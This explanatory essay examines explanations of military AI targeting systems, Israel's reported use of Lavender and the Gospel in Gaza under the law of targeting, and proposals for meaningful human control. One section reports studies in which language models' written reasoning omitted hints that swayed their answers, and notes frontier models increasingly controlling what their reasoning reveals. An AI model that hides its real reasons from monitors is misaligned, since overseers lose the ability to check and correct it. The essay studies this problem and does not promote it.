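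In this case, a military database lists the building as a naval facility. That label alone would add 50 points. The building also stands beside a known base, which alone would add 20. Together they add only 60, because the two facts overlap. If the label is counted first, it adds 50 points and the location adds 10. If the location is counted first, it adds 20 and the label adds 40. The average is 45 for the label and 15 for the location. The remaining inputs do not interact, so their order makes no difference.

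| Input | Points (invented) |
|---|---|
| Average building | 20 |
| Database label: naval facility | +45 |
| Beside a known base | +15 |
| Walled perimeter | +8 |
| Vehicle traffic | +4 |
| Open play area | −7 |
| Total score | 85 |

The building is a school, and the label is years out of date, as it was at Minab. The explanation is still *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what drove the model's output. No analysis of the model can establish whether the label is true, because that depends on the building. The table does give the officer a good idea of where to check, since most of the case rests on one database entry.

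Attributions can mislead people about the model too. A reader might subtract the label's 45 points and conclude that the building would have scored 40 without it. The model would actually give it 45, because the location counts for more when the label is missing. The table divides shared credit according to one definition of fairness, and other definitions would give different results.

Calculating every order is often impractical, so developers use approximations. One alternative is a *surrogate model*, a simple formula or short decision tree that they fit to the complex model's outputs. Marijan cautions that a surrogate may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside the original, and cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

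For images, attribution usually produces a heatmap of the areas that most affected the result. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats a well-known example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, though one shows the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but not how the model used them. If one highlighted the play area in a satellite image, the officer could not tell whether the model had treated it as a playground or a parade ground.

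### Finding the change that would reverse the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The software searches for altered versions of the case that score on the other side of the threshold, and usually selects those with few, small changes. For the invented building, replacing the naval label with a neutral one lowers the score to 45, so the explanation would be that the model would not have proposed this building without the naval label.

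That is arguably more useful to the officer than a list of points, because it identifies a single fact on which the proposal depends. But a case can have many correct counterfactuals. If the building had no base beside it, no wall and no vehicle traffic, it would score 63, also below the threshold. An explanation that gave only this second counterfactual would be true but omit the label. The software's designer decides which one the officer sees.

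Counterfactuals can also be true but useless. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that more collateral would have secured the loan, but has none to offer. The family living in a wrongly listed building would be even worse off, because they would normally not see the explanation and could not correct the database if they did.

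### What a language model writes about its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes their explanations the easiest to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. These models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Developers train many of them to write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends partly on that reasoning, so reading it can reveal mistakes such as a wrong date or a misread report. But the answer also depends on calculations inside the model that never appear as text, and the written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer.

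Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint present, the researchers concluded that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%.

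These models are now old, and the exact percentages are weak evidence about their successors, but the underlying problem remains. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals.

Planners could run into the same problem if they asked a language model to summarise the folder on a potential target. The model might give the wall and the vehicle traffic as its reasons for calling the building military, even though its conclusion depended mostly on the old label. The officer would receive a fluent summary that might be accurate in every sentence but left out the label, the entry that most needed checking.

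### What happens inside the model

Interpretability research tries not to rely on the model's own text. Researchers record the activity inside a model as it processes many inputs and look for patterns that recur when a particular subject comes up. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. If suppressing a pattern linked to naval bases makes the model stop classifying a building as military, this is evidence that the pattern helped cause the result, which a heatmap cannot provide. In principle, this method could also show that the model had detected signs of a school in the image and that the label outweighed them.

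Researchers' names for these patterns are interpretations. A pattern that responded to naval bases in every example they examined might respond to any walled compound near water. A model may also reach the same output by several routes.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and was turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team was having more success at translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If a leading developer with full access to its own models takes that view, an armed force that buys a model from a contractor is unlikely to have a dependable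 account of the model's internal reasoning.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people make better decisions with it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with more than 1,600 online participants, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations. Some participants saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

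People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone in some of the tasks, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they increased trust without helping participants judge the advice better.

Later experiments with language models had similar results. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. They varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

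Letting people ask follow-up questions does not seem to solve the problem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave about 300 people either a dashboard of explanations or a chat interface for questioning the system. Those who used the chat interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Over-reliance was greater when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspected that the explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the system.

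*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason for such results. It argues that explanations help a decision-maker mainly when they make the answer easier to check. A source that the reader can open does this, but highlighted words in a beer review still leave the reader to judge the review. By this standard, the most useful part of an explanation of the invented score would be the date and origin of the database label, with a link to a recent image of the site.

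None of these experiments involved military staff, lethal decisions or a team of reviewers. Trained analysts might question an explanation that an online volunteer would accept, but they would also have less time and an incentive to produce targets. The experiments are still reason enough to doubt that explanations alone will make commanders more careful. An armed force that wants to rely on this effect should first test it on its own staff.

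### The case for requiring explanations

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people inspecting a model, not using it to decide a case. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had driven its answers. The number who suspected that snow mattered rose from 12 to 25.

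A military tester could find similar faults. If most of the military buildings in the training data came from one satellite and most of the civilian ones from another, a model might learn to tell the satellites apart instead of the buildings. It would score well in tests that used the same data and fail in the field. Attribution could reveal the fault before anyone used the system. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen (2024) argues that developers and the authorities who certify a system need explainability to scrutinise it.

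Lawyers who review new weapons have a similar need. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who knows that a weapon recognises tanks by their heat can ask how it would treat a bus with its engine running, but a reviewer with only an accuracy figure would not know to ask this.

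Explanations also let people contest parts of an output. Without an explanation, an intelligence officer who doubts a proposed target can only accept or reject the whole proposal. If the explanation shows that the proposal depends on a database entry, the officer can ask for that entry to be checked. After a mistaken strike, investigators can use the same information to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in its data, and so learn whose work to examine.

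### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

Wood accepts much of this. He thinks explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design or troubleshoot a system, and much less to the soldiers who use it. The user of an autonomous weapon without AI, such as a missile that homes in on radar signals, needs to know when it will work but not why it made a particular turn.

Wood sees problems with relying on explanations from weapons that use opaque AI, whether or not people supervise them. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. A list of possible reasons drawn up beforehand would be either too long to use or too short to cover the situations the weapon might encounter. If a person does supervise the weapon, they may have only moments to decide in combat. A short explanation will omit subtle factors that affected the result, and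 a full one would make sense only to a soldier who was also a computer scientist.

Wood also fears that explanations will do harm. Commanders may believe that anyone with general training can supervise any system that explains itself, and may treat explainability as a formality. He would rather have soldiers train with the particular system until they can predict its behaviour. He compares them to animal handlers, who can learn when to trust an animal without being able to explain what it does.

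This argument is convincing for a weapon that acts in seconds, but weaker for a fixed building on a target list, which planners may review for days. They have time to follow up a database entry, and they could not tell from familiarity with the system that a particular entry was wrong. The comparison with animals also assumes prompt feedback. A handler soon sees whether a dog has found explosives, but a planner who approves hundreds of targets may never learn which of them the software misjudged.

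Familiarity also takes time, which Pentagon policy may not allow. The Department of War's strategy calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Staff who had learned how one model behaves would have to start again with its replacement. Explanations would not solve that problem, since they can encourage the false confidence that Wood describes. But his own remedy depends on staff keeping the same model long enough to learn it, and the strategy gives that up for speed.

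Wood's distinction between designers and users leaves out the courts, legislatures and inspectors to whom users must later answer. Much like troubleshooters, they have weeks or months to investigate, can call on experts and want to know what went wrong. So even if Wood is right that explanations do little for a soldier in combat, explanations could still be valuable for accountability, provided the armed forces keep them and let investigators see them.

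### Explanations from outside the model

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2018 study of machine learning and the use of force, considers what courts should ask for when a case depends on an algorithm. One option, which she calls an *exogenous* explanation, leaves aside the model's internal workings and describes what the developers designed the system to do, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and how well it performed. Courts could then work out, case by case, how much of this information each kind of decision requires.

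For a system that scores buildings, the explanation might be that developers trained it on images of bases from certain regions, that it relies on labels from the official database, that it does not check how old those labels are, and that it misclassified a given share of schools in tests. Developers can write this down before the system is used, without relying on a disputed method for reading the model's internal reasoning. A military lawyer can understand it, and staff would learn from it which checks they must make themselves.

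The Pentagon's traceability principle requires much the same material, since it refers to development processes, data sources and documentation. The approach therefore needs no new technology, but suppliers must disclose how they made their models, and companies that sell general-purpose language models may be unwilling to reveal their training data. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, because test results for one version may not hold for the next.

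The main limitation of Deeks's approach is that it describes the system in general. A model may misclassify 2% of schools in testing, but an officer cannot tell from that figure whether the model has misclassified the building on the screen, nor can an investigator tell why it got this one wrong. For that, they need the inputs the model received in that case and a record of where each came from. Deeks's approach works best alongside such records. Together they would provide most of what an investigator wants, even if the model's internal reasoning remained obscure.

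### How explanations can shift blame

Lima and colleagues raise a different objection, that explanations may make it harder to hold the right people responsible. People commonly blame others based on their reasons for acting. A system that gives reasons for its decisions can therefore look like an agent that deserves blame, although it cannot suffer punishment or make amends. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a system that gives no explanation. When the public blames the system, it places less blame on the company that built it.

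Explanations can also shift blame onto the people affected by a decision. Explaining what would have changed the result may suggest that they could have controlled it. Lima and colleagues discuss patients, job applicants and borrowers, but the same problem could arise in military decisions. For example, "The model would not have flagged him if he had stayed away from that address" may be a correct counterfactual about a man who was visiting his mother. It makes his movements sound like the cause of the attack, rather than the decision to treat them as suspicious.

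Designers choose which explanations a system provides, so they could exploit both effects. But the evidence is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including one in which participants blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. Those experiments show that people blame machines, with or without an explanation. Lima and colleagues suggest that an explanation might increase the blame, but they infer this from theories of how people judge one another.

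The Pentagon's official position, as a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. However, Lima and colleagues note that users, who are closest to the harm, may bear responsibility that belongs to designers.

An explanation on the screen would make it easier to blame only the officer who approved the target. In the invented example, the officer saw that 45 of the 85 points came from a database label, so an inquiry could fairly ask why the officer did not check it, and might then stop there. The explanation would not show the agency that left the label uncorrected for years, the official who bought software that did not check the age of its data, or the commander who set the number of targets to approve that day.

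Lima and colleagues would prefer models that people can understand from the start, and binding regulation over voluntary promises, but they do not conclude that developers should abandon explanations. They also adopt a proposal called *reviewability*, under which an organisation keeps records of the whole process: why it commissioned the system, how developers chose the data and tested the model, how people used it and what happened afterwards. With these records, an inquiry into the school could identify who maintained the label and who approved the software, as well as which officer saw the score.

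## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza and the law of targeting

Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. In the war that followed, the Israeli army used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel proposed buildings. The commanders who approved the strike at Minab apparently did not know that their list contained a school, but officers who used Lavender say the army had measured the system's error rate at about one in ten and accepted it. If so, the legal question is how far commanders may rely on a system that they know is wrong that often.

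### How the systems reportedly worked

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Guardian published their accounts the same day in McKernan and Davies's *The machine did it coldly* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the interviews with the Guardian, so the two reports are one body of evidence.

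According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

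Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable method as *positive-unlabelled learning*, based on a presentation by another Unit 8200 officer. In this method, the developers start with data on some confirmed militants and a much larger population whose status is unknown, and the software ranks people in that population by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. The ranking depends heavily on whom the developers count as confirmed. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Including them would have made the system more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways.

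About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why it had chosen someone. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was male. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, but the number varied with the threshold for selection, which B. said the army lowered on days when it was short of targets.

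Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home, which the air force then bombed, usually at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that this limit dropped to five after a week and later rose again. The limit for senior commanders could exceed 100.

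The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army's target machine produced 100 new targets a day in 2021. In the past, the army sometimes produced 50 a year for Gaza. Each target file contained an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. A directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to strike any target whose estimate was five or fewer. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, but it is unclear how many the Gospel had proposed.

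### The army's account

The Israeli army rejects most of the claims about Lavender. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under its directives and international law. It also said it assesses each target individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

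Nadav Shoshani, an Israeli army spokesman, described Lavender as a database that cross-checks existing information on members of terrorist organisations, not a list of people eligible for attack (Schrader, 2024, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*). He said that analysts do not rely on the database alone to reach a conclusion, that commanders then decide separately whether to attack, and that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

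The army also blames Hamas for civilian deaths, because Hamas places fighters and military equipment among civilians. The six officers partly agreed, but said the army itself chose to attack junior militants at home, where there was usually no military activity.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Shoshani described what directives require, while the officers described what they did under pressure to produce targets. Practice may also have varied between units and weeks, and the officers disagree about timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools.

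### What the figures imply

| Reported figures | Result | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people, 10% of them wrongly marked | 3,700 people | The error rate in the sample held for the whole list |
| 37,000 people, 20 seconds each | About 206 hours of review in total | Every officer worked as B. did |
| 37,000 people, 15 to 20 civilian deaths allowed for each | 555,000 to 740,000 deaths | The army struck every person and used the full allowance |

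The army came nowhere near the maximum in the last row. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. But the calculation shows that a limit on deaths per strike does not, in practice, limit deaths across a campaign, since this one would have allowed between a quarter and a third of Gaza's population to be killed.

The figure of 3,700 is also uncertain. If the sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 2,600 to 4,800. The error rate probably rose whenever the army lowered the threshold, because the additional people resembled known militants less. The check on the sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing.

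Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender's list included all of them, the other roughly 7,000 people on it would have had to be members of Islamic Jihad or people listed by mistake.

The error rate does not show what share of the dead were civilians. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If Lavender correctly marked 90 of 100 men as militants, the other ten were civilians, and the strike on each man killed him and ten other civilians, then 1,010 of the 1,100 dead would be civilians, or 92%.

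### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

The largest new disclosure is the film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which premiered in September 2026 and won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival. According to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026), it draws on conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, whose identities the film-makers protected. The army rejected their testimony. The film has four times as many whistleblowers as the 2024 investigation, though some may have spoken to both.

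By mid-October, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered the investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in the film *NAZA*, according to the headline of Akram-Boshar (2026). The order gives other officers a strong reason not to talk, whatever charges follow.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet discussion two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000 and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues that AI then supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The anecdote supports B.'s description of constant pressure for targets, but it does not establish how many strikes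 began with an AI recommendation.

### Distinction and doubt

Under the rule of distinction, Israel could lawfully attack a junior member of Hamas's armed wing, but police officers, civil defence workers and militants' brothers are normally protected as civilians. Lavender's score does not match this legal line. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the score as the probability that a person belongs to, or is close to, a militant group, but closeness to a group does not make anyone a lawful target.

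The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not joined the protocol, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain applies it only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender reverses the presumption by treating a whole population as suspects. But scoring people comes before any decision to attack them. The reversal happens when a high score is enough to make someone a target and nobody looks for evidence that the person is a civilian.

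No treaty defines doubt as a percentage. An officer who knows only that Lavender was right 90% of the time cannot tell how doubtful a particular case is, because that figure was an average over the list. Suppose 80 of every 100 marked people have high scores and four of them are civilians, while the other 20 are just above the threshold and six of them are civilians. The overall error rate is 10%, but for people near the threshold it is 30%. A defender of Lavender could argue that a 90% chance of being right is better than soldiers often have in a firefight, but in this example the chance is only 70% for people near the threshold.

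B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The only check he described was whether the target was male, which could not catch these mistakes.

### Proportionality

Proportionality requires a judgment about each attack. A numerical limit on civilian deaths can be compatible with this requirement if it works like the American threshold, above which a more senior official must decide. It becomes unlawful when officers treat it as permission to kill any number of civilians below the limit without asking what the attack would achieve. The Israeli officers described a fixed allowance for each junior militant, regardless of his importance, whereas the army says it weighed every case.

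The allowance was high by American standards. +972 Magazine cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State group, who said he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. For low-level commanders, the permitted number was typically zero.

The calculation should also account for uncertainty about the target. Suppose that a man marked as a target has a 90% chance of being a militant and an 80% chance of being at home (the second figure is invented), and that ten relatives are in the house. The expected military gain is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, of the gain from killing one junior militant, while the expected number of civilian deaths is just over ten, because the man himself may be a civilian. A commander who weighs the death of one militant against ten civilians therefore overstates the military advantage.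 The officers said that several strikes hit homes when the target was not inside.

### Precautions

The duty to take precautions applies to the timing, method and weapon of an attack as well as the choice of target. Officers said that they bombed men at home because it was easier to find them there, and that they used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive ones. An army may take shortages into account when it decides what is feasible. But if it could have attacked the same man elsewhere, with less danger to his family and little harm to the operation, the law required it to do so.

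A review longer than 20 seconds would have slowed the campaign, but it seems to have been possible, at least for men whom the army planned to bomb at home and who posed no immediate threat. The obvious defence of the short review is lack of time, and one officer said that war leaves no time to incriminate every target and that it was worth verifying only senior commanders. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 officers. According to Kochavi, the army's target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The army could also have checked fewer people more carefully.

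The law does not require an army to attack every lawful target it can find, so an army that produces targets faster than its staff can verify them can reduce the number of attacks.

### When a commander may rely on a machine

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow his retreat, although they never came. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. This *reasonable commander* standard protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but not one who ignores information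 that was easy to obtain.

Relying on a machine can meet that standard, just as relying on radar or an informant can. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass the legal review that many states require for new weapons, and that the problem lies mainly in how the army used them. An analyst could use a Lavender score as a lead and then look for independent evidence that the person was a militant. If officers treated the same score as an order, the commander would have much weaker grounds for the attack, even though the system might be just as accurate.

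When an army decides whether to adopt a system and how much to check its output, a measured error rate matters more than an explanation. A commander can't tell from a convincing explanation how often such explanations accompany mistakes, but can from a measured error rate. Some lawyers still consider an explanation essential. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, argues that the principle of distinction is at risk when an algorithm cannot provide an explanation for its output or people cannot question that output.

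For Lavender, the right error rate would have been the share of people just above the current threshold who were not lawful targets, including cases where the phone had changed hands. A single figure for affiliation with Hamas was a poor substitute. A fair comparison of Lavender with human analysts would also need the analysts' error rate on the same work. B. said he trusted the statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but none of the published accounts gives the human error rate needed to check this.

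The reasons for a score matter more in an individual case, because they show what to check. If a score depends on a certain phone, a reasonable commander would want someone to check who has been carrying it lately before bombing a house.

### War crimes and the attacker's state of mind

An attack can break the law of targeting without being a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In international conflicts, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Failing to verify a target is not a separate crime in the statute.

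In general, the statute requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sincerely believes that a civil defence worker is a militant does not intend to attack a civilian, even if the belief is careless.

Lawyers dispute whether *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, is enough for a conviction. In Galić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians includes reckless attacks. In 2009, ICC judges in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case read the Rome Statute more narrowly and required the accused to have known that the consequence was almost certain. An earlier ICC chamber had accepted a lower standard. An officer who knew of a 10% chance of error and skipped an easy check might therefore be guilty under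 the tribunal's approach but not under the standard in Bemba's case.

The legal position of someone who approved the whole programme is less clear. If each strike has an independent 10% chance of hitting a misidentified man, the chance that 44 strikes hit none is below 1%. Someone who authorised thousands of strikes could therefore be almost certain that some would kill civilians by mistake, even though nobody knew which ones. A prosecutor could argue that these deaths occurred in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that every general expects some mistakes in a long war, and that expecting them is different from directing an attack at civilians. Courts usually examine particular attacks, so the prosecutor's argument would be hard to win.

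According to the officers, the army often knew roughly how many of the relatives in the house it would kill, so these were not deaths from mistaken identity. A prosecution over them would depend mainly on whether the commander knew that the harm was clearly excessive, and an officer who stayed within an approved limit could say that superiors and lawyers had judged it acceptable. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), the film-makers' own account, goes further and calls the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. If a court found evidence that commanders wanted the families dead, sincere reliance on Lavender would no longer be a defence.

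### Command responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or refer them for prosecution. Civilian leaders are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded clear information. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister Yoav Gallant. One charge is that they are responsible as superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. The court found reasonable grounds for this charge, but said the prosecutor's material supported findings on only two incidents. Israel rejects the charges and the court's jurisdiction.

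The "should have known" standard covers careless commanders, but only when their subordinates have committed crimes. An analyst might trust a score, confirm in 20 seconds that the voice is male, and pass on the name of a civil defence worker who inherited a militant's phone. The analyst would be careless but would not intend to attack a civilian. If nobody else involved in the strike had that intent, there would be no crime of attacking civilians for which the commander could be responsible, however poor the supervision. The deaths of the worker's family might also fall within an allowance for civilian deaths that everyone sincerely believed was lawful. National laws against negligence or dereliction of duty could still apply, but the state that ran the programme would normally have to bring the case.

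### Whether existing law is enough

Chris Jenks, an American law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, questions whether this outcome is a defect. The law already tolerates accidents and lawful civilian deaths when people make the decisions, and inquiries often fail to establish who was responsible. He asks why a mistaken attack on a school should be judged differently because software misidentified it. If a commander uses the same system again after learning of the mistake, a similar mistake is foreseeable and the commander may be liable. If nobody could have foreseen the error, nobody is criminally liable, as with human mistakes. Jenks also discusses a proposal to prosecute people who tested or bought a system if they knew, or should have known, of a dangerous flaw and did nothing.

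His argument is persuasive about unforeseeable errors, but Lavender's reported errors were foreseeable. The army's own sample had shown that about one in ten selections was wrong, and officers knew the common causes. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the practice broke existing rules, because skipping feasible checks breaches the duty to take precautions whether or not anyone committed a crime. A new criminal offence of recklessly failing to verify a target would cover the careless analyst and the commander who set the pace, but it would also make some officers afraid to act on incomplete information, which war often forces them to do.

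The army and its officers disagree about what happened in Gaza, and neither the current rules nor a new offence would settle those facts. Khachatryan recommends tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. For Lavender, these would show the threshold in force each day, the intelligence an analyst opened before approving a name, how long the review took and how many civilians the army expected to kill. A court could then check the army's claim that an analyst examined each target independently.

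## The proposal to require meaningful human control

The Israeli army defended Lavender by saying that people approved every target, and the Pentagon likewise holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for AI tools. Campaigners and many governments want international law to require more than approval. They call for *meaningful human control*. The term is disputed, but it roughly means that people must understand and influence a use of force well enough to be responsible for it. Supporters include the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where a person merely clicks to approve whatever a machine proposes.

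### From a campaign briefing to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots*, a critique of that policy, the group asked what the promise meant and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the group by Roff and Moyes (2016), gives two premises behind the idea. The first is that almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantial sense.

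That second premise applies to an officer approving a target list as much as to a weapon's operator. But governments took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The talks have therefore concentrated on autonomous weapons. The treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could thus draft rules without first agreeing whether the rules would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

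Definitions of meaningful human control vary. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier surveys to identify four common elements:

- The operators have enough training and information to make informed decisions.
- They have the means and the time to intervene.
- The system behaves predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers the system's whole life, from design to decommissioning.

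An officer who has the power to reject a target but only seconds to consider it would lack the second element.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems made up of people, machines and organisations, and set two conditions for control.

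*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a fact changes in a way that gives those people a reason not to attack, the system should behave differently. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it is likely to have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

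A commander who approves a list of targets compiled by software may want to attack military buildings and spare schools. One test of tracking is whether a building would drop off the list if it became a school. At Minab, the building stayed on the list because nobody corrected the database entry. This failure would have occurred with or without AI, since the system that has to track the commander's reasons includes the database and the people who maintain it.

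A list can also change for the wrong reasons. One Israeli officer said that the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it was short of targets. If so, people were added because the army wanted more targets, not because the evidence about them had become stronger. An officer's approval would improve tracking only if the officer could respond to facts that the software had missed. An officer who checks only that a voice is male makes the process responsive to just one more fact, the target's sex.

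Tracing fails if nobody meets both parts of the condition. A developer may understand how the model makes mistakes but consider the customer responsible for its use. The commander may accept responsibility for the attack but not know that the software never checks the age of its data. Together they meet the condition, but neither does individually. Better training for the commander could fix this. It would need to cover what the system can do and where it is likely to fail, as the condition requires, but not the model's internal workings.

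On this account, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A missile defence system that fires without human approval could satisfy both conditions if its designers had tested it well and a commander who understood its limits had switched it on. Even if an officer approves every target individually, neither condition may be met.

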